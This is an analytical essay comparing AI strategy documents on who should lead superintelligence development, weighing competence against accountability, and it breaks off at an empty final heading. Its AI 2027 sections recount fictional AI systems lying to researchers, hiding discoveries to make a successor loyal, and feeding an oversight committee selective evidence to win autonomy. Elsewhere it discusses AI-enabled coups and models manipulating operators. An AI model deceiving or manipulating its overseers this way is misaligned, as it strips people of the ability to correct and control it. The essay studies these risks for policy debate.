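# Who is assumed to lead advanced AI, and how far that leader is trusted, in AI strategy documents

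## The documents and the question that divides them

A small number of essays, scenarios and policy papers discuss who should build the most advanced artificial intelligence. Most of their writers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people at most cognitive work, followed by superintelligence, which is AI much better than the best people at every cognitive task. The writers disagree about whether one project or several should build these systems, in good part because they imagine different leaders.

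Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, expects a single project under the US government to build superintelligence by 2030. *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), a scenario from the nonprofit AI Futures Project, also has superintelligence arriving in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments do nothing drastic. But it calls for "multiple companies across multiple countries" to approach superintelligence slowly (quoted in Axios' *First look*, 2026).

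Diplomacy explains some of the gap, since Aschenbrenner expects a race with China and Plan A depends on a verified deal with it. Some of the gap also comes from who is assumed to hold power. Aschenbrenner imagines a company chief who could overthrow a government, and prefers a constitutional state with courts and a chain of command. Someone who accepts his whole forecast but imagines that state led by a president who ignores the courts has much less reason to want the project Aschenbrenner describes.

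### Leaders, leads and who owns what

The leading actor, or leader, is the company, government or consortium that builds or controls the most advanced AI in a document's scenario. Concentration means that one project, or a very few, holds the most advanced AI, while diffusion means that many companies or countries hold AI close to that level.

Whether a rival a few months behind counts as "close" depends on how fast the leader is improving. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors trail it by three to nine months. By June 2027 in the story, AI systems do most of OpenBrain's research, and its algorithms (its training methods, as distinct from its computing power) improve ten times as fast as they would with human researchers alone. A rival three months behind then lacks what would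 have been thirty months of algorithmic progress at the old pace, so the same lag can mean diffusion one year and concentration the next.

Whether any company will have such a lead is a separate question. In a discussion of the critique *Thoughts on AI 2027*, one commenter, who refers to the scenario team's wargames, concedes that the race now looks closer than the scenario assumed but still calls a single front-runner a reasonable guess.

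A leader can also lose its lead through theft. A trained AI system consists of a file of numbers called model weights, and anyone who copies the file has the system. Theft therefore spreads the technology without anyone having decided to share it, which is why security comes up in nearly every argument about concentration.

The word "government" also covers different arrangements. Aschenbrenner expects something like the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture that companies enter more or less voluntarily. He allows that the army might employ AI researchers, but doesn't expect it. The arrangement he expects is soft nationalisation, in which the government directs AI companies by contract, law or joint management without taking ownership. OpenBrain starts out as a company leader but ends up in a similar arrangement when the White House expands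 its contract with the company and puts officials on a joint management committee. The "government" leader in one document can therefore look much like the "company" leader in another, and telling them apart depends on who makes the final decision when the two sides disagree.

A consortium is an organisation that several states found and govern to build or own a technology. The usual examples are CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and Intelsat, which the United States and its allies set up in 1964 to own a global communications satellite system. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, applies the Intelsat example to AI. Its definition of AGI is stricter than the one above, because it requires AI to perform as well as the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. Such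 differences in definition matter when two documents appear to disagree about when a leader will need supervision.

### Two ways for a leader to fail

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. If a leader builds very capable AI and alignment fails, the result may be loss of control, in which misaligned AI rather than any human decides what happens. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote both AI Futures scenarios, thinks loss of control is more likely than not under current race conditions, according to a summary of a 2026 interview with him, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. His reasons are that progress would be too fast, the systems too unfamiliar and their work too complex for people to understand.

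The other failure is a power grab, in which a person or small group uses AI to take power without legal right. This requires AI that obeys them, so a leader who solves alignment has dealt with the first danger but may have made the second worse. The AI now reliably does what someone wants, and the outcome depends on who that is. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, sums up the future that *AI 2027* portrays as "oligarchy or extinction". Oligarchy roughly matches the power grab, and extinction the first failure.

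Documents that treat "safety" as a single quantity tend to blur these together. It helps to ask about two separate properties of the leader.

Competence is the leader's ability to secure, align and manage the AI it builds. It matters mainly for loss of control, because good intentions and accountability to voters don't make a misaligned system safer. Someone has to notice the warning signs and interpret them correctly, often under pressure, which is why the definition includes management. In Aschenbrenner's example, a project's alignment measurements look ambiguous, and its staff must decide whether to delay the next training run by three months while intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead.

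Accountability is the power of others to see what the leader does, to stop it and to replace it. It matters mainly for the risk of a power grab. Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and technicians, some of whom may refuse. Aschenbrenner counts generals who refuse illegal orders among the checks on the US government. In a footnote about company chiefs, he also remarks that a coup with superintelligence wouldn't need employees' cooperation, since AI would by then have replaced most of them. The same reasoning applies to government leaders. If AI replaces the people inside the project who could refuse, the remaining checks have to come from outside bodies that can see what the project is doing and have some means of stopping it.

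The three parts of accountability don't always occur together. In *AI 2027*, the public learns about a possibly misaligned system only because a whistleblower leaks a memo. Officials then gain seats on the company's management committee, consider replacing the chief executive, and back off after employees protest. They can see what the company is doing and can perhaps stop it, but they can't easily replace its leaders.

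The word "mainly" is needed in both cases. Outsiders who can see into a project can also catch its technical mistakes. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be open about everything except the weights, so that others can check their work. Competence can also make a power grab easier, because a leader who guards the weights well, prevents leaks and gets its AI to follow instructions exactly has most of what a usurper would need. More competence reduces the risk of losing control of AI, but its effect on the risk of a power grab depends on how much accountability comes with it.

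### The documents compared

The table lists the main documents, and two of its entries cover more than one proposal. Several writers have called for a "CERN for AI", but they disagree about whether the joint laboratory should replace private developers or work alongside them. The Intelsat entry covers Forethought's 2025 report and a 2026 proposal. The last row is *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who would leave development with companies but open their shares to investors around the world. The six names for Plan A come from a forum discussion, *AI 2040 Plan A thread*.

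| Document | Author | Date | Assumed leader | Genre | Verdict on concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | US government, directing merged companies | Forecast and argument | In favour: one American-led project with allied democracies |
| *AI 2027* | Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Dean, Alexander | April 2025 | One private company, later with a joint government committee | Forecast | Predicts it, recommends neither ending |
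| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Larsen, Dean, Halstead, Lifland, Greenblatt, Kokotajlo | July 2026 | Existing companies in several countries, under US–Chinese supervision | Recommendation, told as a scenario | Against |
| CERN-type proposals | Various | Various | Consortium of states with a joint laboratory | Institutional design | In favour of pooling; split on whether private developers continue |
| Intelsat-type proposals | Forethought (2025 report) | 2025 and 2026 | Consortium in which the US has the largest vote | Institutional design | The 2025 report leaves the question open |
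| *Open Global Investment* | Bostrom | 2025 | One or more companies with shareholders worldwide | Institutional design | Compatible with one company or several |

### Predicting a leader and recommending one

The genre column matters as much as the verdict column, because someone can forecast that a company will lead while dreading the result. Quoting such a forecast as support for company leadership is a mistake. It is easy to make because a detailed story about a leader reads a lot like a plan to put that leader in place.

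Aschenbrenner's main claim is that the government will take charge of superintelligence whether or not anyone likes it. He calls this claim "not normative, but descriptive," and says that the government's competence remains an open question. But he also calls the government project the only sane option, and argues that if it is inevitable, it had better start early. That advice is only as good as the forecast it relies on. Someone who doubts that the government will step in can still accept his reasons for wanting it to, but those reasons then have to justify the project without the claim that it is inevitable.

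The disclaimer in *AI 2027* goes further, describing the work as "not a recommendation or exhortation". The scenario has two endings. OpenBrain races on in one and slows down in the other. The authors wrote the slowdown ending as the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same branching point. They say they prefer slowing down to racing but do not endorse many of the choices in either branch. They also promised policy recommendations that would look quite different.

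*Plan A* contains those recommendations. Four of its six authors (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and Dean) also wrote *AI 2027*, so largely the same people who in 2025 predicted a single dominant company recommended many developers in 2026. The two positions are consistent because OpenBrain, the dominant company in *AI 2027*, is a prediction, and it is close to the opposite of the arrangement they recommend.

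The opposite mistake is to read a recommendation as evidence of how a leader will behave. Alexander, who contributed some writing to Plan A but speaks only for himself, explains that the scenario assumes America makes only good choices, while other countries act as they naturally would. The AI Futures Project considers the plan plausible enough to aim for, which is a weaker claim than saying that anyone will carry it out.

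Institutional designs are conditional in another way. Forethought's report considers how to organise an international AGI project if there is going to be one. Forethought does not claim that such a project is the right approach, or that Intelsat is clearly a better model than CERN or the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb. Counting the report as support for concentration would therefore attribute to Forethought a position it deliberately does not take.

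### What the evidence can establish about a leader

The documents also rely on different kinds of evidence, some more useful than others for judging whether to trust a leader.

An argument from institutions starts with rules and habits that have already restrained powerful people. It can show that courts, legislatures and military norms have held up under past pressures, which is evidence about accountability. That record is weaker evidence about competence, because a well-restrained government can still be bad at running a difficult technical project. It also doesn't settle whether the old restraints would work once AI has replaced the people who applied them.

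A scenario is judged by whether its sequence of events is coherent. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out the decisions of governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people. This process can reveal a leader's incentives and the decisions that a handful of people would have to make quickly, but it yields informed opinion about how a leader would behave. *AI 2027* calls its own task impossible, compares it to predicting the course of a third world war, and says that its forecasts become substantially more uncertain after 2026.

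Forethought treats Intelsat as proof that states can jointly build a commercially and strategically important technology. One success shows that this is possible, but not that states would probably do it again. Forethought itself lists differences between the two cases, including that AI has higher stakes and more important military uses, and that governments have so far been less involved in it than they were in satellites.

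In theoretical models, the leader's character is usually an assumption. A modeler might assume how careful a developer is and how much it wants to win, then work out what happens as competitors join the race. This helps identify which assumption a conclusion depends on, but it doesn't show whether a particular government or company fits that assumption.

The remaining evidence is what companies and governments have done with the AI they already have. This is the most direct evidence, but it comes from weaker systems and from leaders whom others can still stop. I expect bad conduct in these conditions to count for more than good conduct, because a leader that behaves badly while the stakes are lower has failed the easier test, and good behaviour under supervision is weak evidence of how the same leader would act without it.

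## Argument from institutions: the US government in Situational Awareness

Aschenbrenner's case for a government leader rests on a long record of restraint. American presidents and generals have had the means to seize power for generations and haven't done so, and he trusts the institutions behind that record more than anything an AI company has devised. The argument in *The Project* has four premises:

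- Superintelligence will be a military technology before it is anything else.
- No company can keep it from a foreign intelligence service that badly wants it.
- No chief executive should have sole command of something so powerful.
- Only the US government has a chain of command that has controlled comparable power for a long time.

Situational Awareness concludes that the leading American AI companies should merge into one effort under government direction. Its arguments about weapons and espionage give the government a reason to step in. The case for trusting the government afterwards depends on the arguments about command, which are harder to defend.

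### Superintelligence as a weapon

Aschenbrenner expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and speed it up enormously. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, an earlier chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he argues that whoever has superintelligence first could use billions of automated scientists to develop weapons and fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. His main example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had at least as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, but the coalition's equipment was decades ahead, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. He puts the dead at 292 for the coalition and 20,000 to 50,000 for Iraq. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons, because swarms of tiny drones might find and sabotage its missiles and submarines.

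The Gulf War is evidence about equipment that an army already has in the field. Aschenbrenner also assumes that a research lead would turn into equipment within a year or two, which depends on robot factories that nobody has built. He admits that frictions could slow this down, but argues that superhuman hacking might disable an enemy's forces without much new hardware, so a lead of a few months could be enough. This is easier to believe, and it is enough for the argument, because a government that expects a system to be able to shut down an army will want to control that system, even if it doubts the claims about drones.

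Aschenbrenner wants the military's exclusive control of superintelligence to be temporary, with civilian products following once "the initial peril has passed". He compares this to nuclear technology, where the government kept the weapons and private companies later built power stations, and to Boeing, which made bombers with the military before using the technology in the 707 airliner. He doesn't say who would decide that the peril has passed. Presumably the government would, even though it gains the most from the emergency.

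### What the threat of theft justifies

In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner worries about the theft of model weights and algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that companies use to train their systems. His evidence dates from 2024. Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security of any AI company, admitted to being at level 0 on its own published scale of 0 to 4. Level 4 would give it some chance of resisting the most capable states. An unnamed security expert told him that even after a crash programme by private companies, China could probably still steal the weights of an AGI if it made the theft its top priority, and that getting the probability below ten per cent would take more or less a government project.

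Unlike companies, the government can vet staff intensely, threaten leakers with prison and guard a data centre like a military base. Companies also have a commercial reason to hold back on security. A measure that slows one company's research by ten per cent puts it at a disadvantage to its rivals, although the country would be better off if every company adopted it.

Kokotajlo opposes a single project but accepts most of this. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, he reports that security experts at major AI companies assume China has probably already penetrated those companies and could take whatever it really wanted.

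It's less clear how well the government would do. Aschenbrenner concedes that its record isn't perfect, and his own list of successful espionage operations includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government. The Manhattan Project also failed to keep its work from the Soviet Union, which spied on it while the two countries were allies, as Kokotajlo mentions in interview excerpts published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). An AI project would also face more security problems than a bomb project. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* points out that anyone with unrestricted access could easily copy the weights, though they may run to terabytes, and that a national project would have to invent defences against AI-specific attacks.

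Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report from the firm Gladstone AI, add that American data centres depend on Chinese components, some of which could contain surveillance or sabotage devices. Moving that manufacturing to the United States would take years, so a national project started now would have to buy many of the same parts as the companies it replaced.

Aschenbrenner says security alone is, in some sense, enough to make the government project necessary. This goes too far, because intelligence agencies could vet a company's staff and guard its buildings while the company kept deciding what to train and when to release it. Harris and Harris want the government to help secure the existing companies even if it never starts its own project. The threat of theft is a good reason for the government to protect companies, but it is a reason to take command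 of them only if protecting them turns out to be impossible otherwise.

### Why Aschenbrenner trusts the chain of command

Aschenbrenner begins his argument for government command of advanced AI with who would otherwise have it. He asks readers to imagine Elon Musk with final authority over the nuclear arsenal, or a nonprofit board that could decide to seize it. He adds that AI companies have such poor internal controls that an ordinary, unvetted employee might misuse the system unnoticed. He writes that the special governance structures AI companies designed for themselves "collapsed the first time they were tested", presumably referring to OpenAI's 2023 board crisis.

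Situational Awareness argues for trusting the US government instead. Aschenbrenner calls his argument Burkean, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who defended inherited institutions. Burke argued that long use had tested them in ways no designer could foresee. Aschenbrenner observes that the US military could already take over the country, but laws, courts and professional norms have kept it from doing so. He adds that nobody tries to check the government's nuclear power by letting private companies have their own nuclear arsenals.

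*Situational Awareness* says parenthetically that the country will need the government for superintelligence "regardless of the Administration". This dismisses the worry about a president who ignores the courts. If presidents have been restrained partly by their own willingness to obey rulings, two centuries of mostly compliant presidents are weaker evidence for the strength of institutions than they seem.

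Aschenbrenner infers from the US government's past that it will be accountable, but he is much more cautious about its competence. He says he is "not confident that a government project would be competent" at managing the intelligence explosion, and he calls its competence perhaps the most important free variable, meaning one that people can still influence.

The history Aschenbrenner tells supports that caution. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the possibility of an atomic bomb in 1939, and the government set up an advisory committee. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a grant of $6,000, worth about $135,000 today. In 1941 the committee spent months ignoring a British report that concluded a bomb was inevitable, and the full programme began only that December. Leo Szilard, the physicist who drafted Einstein's letter, thought that slow officials had delayed the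 project by at least a year. Aschenbrenner sees the same pattern in the Covid pandemic, when officials dismissed the threat until March 2020 and Congress then appropriated more than a tenth of GDP within weeks.

These precedents are good evidence that the American government can mobilise money and people once it takes a threat seriously, but weaker evidence that it would make good technical judgements under uncertainty. The government could partly make up for its late start on the bomb by spending more. If a superintelligence project misreads an ambiguous alignment test, spending more afterwards may not help.

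The government's ability to raise money also matters less than it did in 1941, because private investors can already pay for an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4 per cent of GDP in their most expensive years, which would be about $100 billion today. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* notes that this is roughly the yearly investment committed to Stargate, a data-centre project that private companies are building.

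Aschenbrenner prefers the government, even though it might well be incompetent, partly because he thinks the companies are worse. In his view, they haven't shown the competence or seriousness that their own claims about AI would require, and competition could push them all to race through the intelligence explosion. A merged project would have no American rivals, so it could use some of its lead for safety, for example by delaying for six months to check that its systems were aligned. This assumes that foreign rivals don't speed up in response. He considers regulation too slow because he expects conditions to change every week and the decisions to resemble those of a war.

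Aschenbrenner's comparison of the government with the AI companies is a little unfair to the companies, because he judges them by what they had done by 2024 and the government by what it might do once it takes AI seriously. On its own AI record by 2024, the government would have looked less technically competent than the companies, since it had never built a leading AI system.

A sane chain of command is one of Aschenbrenner's main reasons for choosing the government. Yet near the end of the chapter, he lists what that chain would look like, and how the checks and balances would work, among the questions people still need to answer, and he complains that almost nobody has thought about them. He is right that the courts and the constitution have a long record, but he expects others to design the structure that would connect them to a superintelligence project.

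### The design, and who could stop the project

Aschenbrenner acknowledges that if the government contracted with AI companies as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, the companies would have a larger role than is usual for a weapon of mass destruction. Private firms make components for nuclear weapons, but the government never lets them possess a finished weapon.

Congress would supply trillions of dollars and act as a check. Aschenbrenner doesn't want to repeat the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which the government hid from Congress and even from the vice president, so he suggests that the Senate confirm the AI project's key officials.

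Situational Awareness also calls for two international arrangements. The first is a close alliance to build superintelligence, which would include Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO democracies. It is modelled on the Quebec Agreement, a wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' nuclear work and promised not to use the bomb against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. The second would cover a much wider group of countries, including non-democracies, and is based on Atoms for Peace, the American programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. These countries would receive the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise that the alliance wouldn't use it offensively against them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on dangerous uses.

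Senate confirmation would let outsiders see who runs the project and reject bad candidates. But it happens only once, before an official starts the job, and gives the Senate no way to remove someone who later abuses the position. The Quebec model gives allies something closer to a veto. Aschenbrenner thinks allies would provide helpful checks, and they might if they had staff inside the project or controlled something it needed, such as its chip supply. But the Quebec Agreement was secret, so it's an odd model for public accountability, and an ally's refusal to consent doesn't physically prevent anyone from using the technology.

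Control over money ought to be the strongest of these checks, because Congress could stop the project by refusing to fund it, but this works only if the project depends on public funds. By May 2026, Congress had appropriated far less than the trillions Aschenbrenner predicted, according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a review of his forecasts. Harris and Harris doubt that the government could pay for the whole project. They report that the largest data-centre companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, already close to a fifth of the federal discretionary budget. They suggest that private investors should keep paying for advances in capability, in exchange for profits from whatever the project can safely sell, while public money pays for security and oversight.

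If so, a congressional funding cutoff would take money from security and oversight, while work on capabilities could continue. Harris and Harris also recommend appropriations that don't expire at year's end, so that budget fights can't freeze the project. Steady funding would make the project more competent but also harder to stop. They note that Congress rarely grants such money because doing so means giving up some of its power.

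### What a president can do with a warhead

Aschenbrenner's nuclear comparison is a persuasive argument against letting companies control superintelligence, since hardly anyone wants companies to have their own nuclear weapons. It is much less persuasive as evidence that a president could be trusted with superintelligence.

Kokotajlo explains why in the excerpts from Rodriguez and Cox. He was discussing arms control and why Americans should want an AI deal with China, not replying to Aschenbrenner, but his point applies directly. Nobody seriously worries that a president will use the nuclear arsenal to become dictator, because it's hard to see how he would do it. He could hardly threaten to bomb the cities that voted against him. "Nukes are very clearly a weapon that you use against enemy nations," Kokotajlo says. Superintelligence, by contrast, would be extremely effective at everything,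 including domestic politics.

If nuclear weapons wouldn't help a president take over the country, then the fact that no president has used them to do so is very weak evidence about the checks on presidents. The nuclear chain of command has succeeded in preventing accidental and unauthorised attacks, and even there Aschenbrenner writes in *Situational Awareness* that humanity barely escaped destroying itself during the Cold War.

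The practical rules of nuclear command don't transfer easily to AI either. Harris and Harris point out that the operators of a nuclear weapon choose roughly where to aim it and whether to launch. But people can ask an AI system for almost anything. Requiring two officers to agree to a launch works because both understand what a launch is. A second officer reviewing a long set of instructions to a superintelligence has to work out what those instructions will lead to, and may need another AI's help to do it.

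Kokotajlo mentions another difference between nuclear weapons and AI, which concerns competence. A country's own warheads are very unlikely to go off by accident, but he thinks there's a serious chance that its AI systems would turn on it. A military that is excellent at guarding warheads has learned to protect them from other people, but it hasn't had to deal with a weapon that might deceive its guards.

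### The best reply for Aschenbrenner

The army is a better example than the warhead, and Situational Awareness mentions it too. Kokotajlo's objection doesn't apply to it, because an army is very useful in domestic politics. It can occupy the capital and arrest the legislature, as armies in many countries have done. The American army has never overthrown the federal government, which is evidence about how American institutions restrain people who could seize power at home.

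Soldiers can refuse orders, but AI could replace them, just as it could replace a project's staff. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that the heads of AI projects could build military robots that are secretly loyal to them and use the robots to stage a coup, even in an established democracy.

Aschenbrenner describes much the same danger in *The Free World Must Prevail*. A single political leader could control a perfectly obedient robotic army and police force, and would no longer have to fear coups or popular uprisings. He says this about dictators, chiefly China's, but the same could happen in a country that was not already a dictatorship. He also writes that anyone who holds superintelligence will face a terrible temptation to crush opposition with it, and that this will be hard to resist. For the United States, he hopes to rely on "the wisdom of the Framers" of the constitution,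 but they assumed that a president's orders would pass through many people who could refuse them.

Another reply would work even if the constitutional record were weaker. Everything Kokotajlo says about a president also applies to a chief executive, who doesn't face elections or the Senate. Private ownership also might not keep superintelligence away from a president for long. Aschenbrenner expects the federal government to step in if any company builds it. A president who wanted to abuse superintelligence could then take over the company's system in an emergency, under rules he improvised. A project that Congress had set up years earlier would at least have Senate-confirmed officials, lawful procedures and overseers who knew what to look for.

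This is probably the best case for the project, though it's no longer a Burkean one. The argument is only that the old institutions are better than a company board and that early government involvement is better than a late seizure, not that those institutions are up to the task. It also assumes that the choice is between one government project and one or a few secretive companies. Kokotajlo rejects that choice in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He says that making a company fully open to the government would only shift the problem, since the president might secretly order the AI systems to be loyal to him in a constitutional crisis. He wants the public to be able to see how developers train them. When the interviewer asks whether that would stop a president determined to become a dictator, he says he doesn't think so.

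### A government project with new checks

Harris and Harris spent a year studying how a US superintelligence project could work and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals and constitutional lawyers. They start from premises very close to Aschenbrenner's. They think superintelligence will be the decisive national security technology and that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. They also want democratic control over the project. But they think the existing checks on power would fail because nobody designed them for superintelligence.

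Harris and Harris worry that if the project succeeds in keeping its weights secure and controlling the AI, a few people will hold more power than anyone in history. One of them may be a political appointee with a four-year term who wasn't chosen with that power in mind. He could use the AI to mislead the officials who supervise him. The AI might also become persuasive enough to manipulate its operators, so they don't think appointing good people would be enough.

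They leave many details open, such as how many people should have to approve a major decision. Some of their proposals are fairly specific:

- Overseers should talk to the technical researchers directly. People in both government and the companies complained that company policy teams filter what officials hear.
- Researchers should have strong whistleblower protection and a duty to report problems.
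- Nobody should be able to use a highly persuasive AI system alone.
- Operators could make narrow, urgent decisions themselves, much as some base commanders have delegated authority to launch nuclear weapons. Larger decisions would go to someone with more democratic accountability.
- The project must be able to halt after a serious security breach, or if the evidence suggests that the AI will be too hard to control, or if the oversight itself is close to failing.

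Harris and Harris also answer Aschenbrenner's question about the government's competence. Most of the energy, defence and national security specialists they asked thought the government would run such a project badly from day to day. They therefore propose a partnership in which companies do the technical work and the government, probably through the Department of Energy, supervises them and closely monitors security, control of the AI and the chain of command.

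Much of the evidence comes from anonymous interviews, and the published report is heavily redacted, so outsiders can't check a good deal of it. The doubts about government management still deserve some weight, because some came from people who worked in the government and had no obvious reason to disparage it.

Harris and Harris still prefer an American project to superintelligence controlled by Xi Jinping, the alternative they fear most. They say that a US project is much more likely to have public oversight and limits on individual power, but that Americans would be responsible for building these in from the start. Aschenbrenner mostly treats accountability as something the government would bring to the project, while Harris and Harris think the project would lack it until someone added it.

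Other writers who take the race with China seriously have reached a similar view. *liberty by design* calls for the United States to modernise its military and government with AI, but warns that if the country automates them without also upgrading the checks on its leaders, Americans "may never be free again". *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes seven safety features for a scenario in which the US government develops AGI under its direct control.

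Harris and Harris acknowledge that new checks would slow the project, and that each additional person who knows its secrets could leak them. Speed and security therefore both favour a small group with few overseers. The checks also have to be in place before anyone needs them. Aschenbrenner expects the government to be "incredibly late and hamfisted", and to act only after some frightening demonstration of what AI can do. If he is right, the government would be designing its oversight during the emergency, when the people running the project would have the best excuse for postponing it.

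## Scenarios and simulations: a private company in AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, the government acts much as Aschenbrenner expects. Officials leave the fictional company OpenBrain in charge of the most advanced AI until a leaked memo causes a public panic, then set up oversight within the month. Over about three years in the story, control passes from the company's management to a committee of executives and officials. The month-by-month format requires specifying who could overrule whom at each step, which an argument about institutions can leave vague.

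### How the authors built the story

AI 2027 was written one period at a time, starting from the present, by repeatedly asking what would happen next. When a draft reached an ending, the team scrapped it and began again, many times, until they had a version they found plausible. That version became the race ending, in which misaligned AI kills almost everyone in 2030. The team then went back to October 2027 and wrote the more hopeful slowdown ending, this time working towards a result they had picked in advance.

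Tabletop exercises and outside comments helped remove implausible steps from AI 2027. Expert readers can object to a step that no president would take, but they can't say how often a president would take a plausible one. A long story is also improbable even if every step in it is reasonable. If a story has ten steps, each 80 per cent likely given the ones before, it has about an 11 per cent chance of happening as told.

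AI 2027 uses a fictional company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one. OpenBrain's behavior is a guess about how a typical leading AI company would act, informed partly by co-author Daniel Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI. The scenario can show where that behavior would lead and how an early decision makes a later one harder, but it isn't evidence that any real company behaves this way.

AI 2027 says that AI progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than it describes. In its scenario, the people in charge lose their chance to stop the AI during the last three months of that year. At a fifth of the speed, those three months would become fifteen, and the committee in charge might do better with the extra time.

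### From company to committee

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain begins as an ordinary company with commercial rivals. In late 2026 the Defense Department starts to hire it directly for cyber work, data analysis and research. By February 2027 the executive branch is basically the only actor that can still stop the company, so its managers brief officials on a new model, Agent-2, to stay on good terms. When someone mentions nationalisation, the president defers to his advisers, tech industry leaders who oppose it, and only adds security requirements to the company's contract.

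China steals Agent-2 soon afterwards. The US government puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team and, by May, requires anyone who works on its models to have a security clearance. In August officials draw up a plan to take data centres from trailing companies and give them to OpenBrain under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. These measures make OpenBrain more secure or stronger, but they don't give officials a say in what models the company trains or how it uses them.

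They get that say in October, when the White House sets up the joint management committee, called the Oversight Committee. Company leaders and officials both have votes on the committee, so the overseers share responsibility for the project they oversee. The AI Futures Project's own summary of the story adds that the executives and senior defence officials who decide whether to slow the research stand to lose a lot of power if they do.

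The decision concerns Agent-4, an AI system that is better at AI research than any human. Some OpenBrain researchers tell the committee that Agent-4 may be working against them and ask for all internal use of it to stop. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and in the slowdown ending, it votes 6–4 to slow down.

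If the same ten people vote in both endings, two of them changing their minds is enough to change the outcome. *AI 2027* attributes the vote to slow down to public pressure and the members' own fears of misalignment, but both are also present in the race ending. The scenario therefore offers almost no evidence about which way such a committee would vote, though it does offer an argument that the vote could be close and that very few people would take part.

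OpenBrain loses its lead by slowing down. To restore it, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 per cent. The plan works because the heads of those companies agree not to sue and to accept token payments in return for joining the merged project. The committee now consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president.

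This is close to the merged national project that Aschenbrenner wants, and it comes late and in an emergency, as he predicts. But the merger removes a check on OpenBrain as well as a competitor, because executives who might have exposed its mistakes or lobbied for rules to restrain it now sit on its committee.

### Secrecy, security and the people left out

Only a small group knows what Agent-2 can do: the team that built it, OpenBrain's leadership and security staff, a few dozen officials, and the Chinese spies who have infiltrated the company. Safety researchers had long warned that AI able to automate AI research would be dangerous, and OpenBrain cites this danger as a reason not to tell the public.

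This secrecy makes OpenBrain less competent as well as less accountable. When it discovers the problem with Agent-4, it has about ten people inside the project with at least a year's experience of aligning AI more capable than humans. In the slowdown ending, it brings in several dozen outside specialists, which quintuples its expertise. They question isolated copies of Agent-4, catch them in contradictory lies, and work out that Agent-4 has been hiding discoveries it could use to make its successor loyal to itself. In the race ending, OpenBrain does not bring in the specialists, and the lies are never proven. The specialists' success is a choice made in writing the scenario, and AI 2027 acknowledges that this ending makes optimistic technical assumptions, but it still illustrates well how openness could prevent a technical failure.

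OpenBrain's choice to put speed ahead of security in 2026 makes slowing down much harder to justify in 2027. In early 2026, the company is about as secure as a typical fast-growing technology company with 3,000 employees, and its security team mostly can't adopt measures that would slow research. Its security improves, but not enough to keep a determined state out. DeepCent is about six months behind in mid-2026. After the theft of Agent-2, the gap narrows to two months, and that narrow lead becomes the main argument against slowing down in October 2027.

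The government's security clearance process also sidelines or dismisses employees sympathetic to AI safety, for fear that they might become whistleblowers. One person leaks the memo anyway, and almost everything that Congress, the public and foreign governments do about Agent-4 follows from that leak. If the process had been slightly better at removing potential whistleblowers, the White House would have felt much less pressure to set up a committee.

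America's allies have even less influence over the decisions. OpenBrain had promised to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deploying them, but it counts only external deployment, so it can use a model inside the company for months without breaking its promise. When the memo leaks, European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. These countries have no vote on the committee and apparently nothing it needs. In the race ending, China's leader later offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the president that America shouldn't stop when it is winning, and he agrees.

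### A committee that believes what it is shown

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain makes a few quick fixes that remove the warning signs without solving the problem. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect and extend Agent-4's power. By November, Agent-5 understands which evidence would sway the committee. It suppresses evidence that would make the committee stop the project and supplies evidence that would win Agent-5 more freedom. Committee members are delighted with the results and give it more autonomy.

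In AI 2027, humans can still shut the AI down until about the end of 2027. The committee has the power to stop the project, but Agent-5 has corrupted all its sources of information. The committee is also used to trusting the system, since it decided some time ago that things were probably fine and nothing bad has happened since.

This failure depends little on OpenBrain being a private company. Officials already sit on the committee, the president backs it, and the armed forces adopt the AI with some discomfort. A government laboratory that relied on its own AI for evidence about that AI could make the same mistake. More safety staff or less concern for speed might prevent it, but public ownership alone wouldn't provide either.

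### What the committee does with its power

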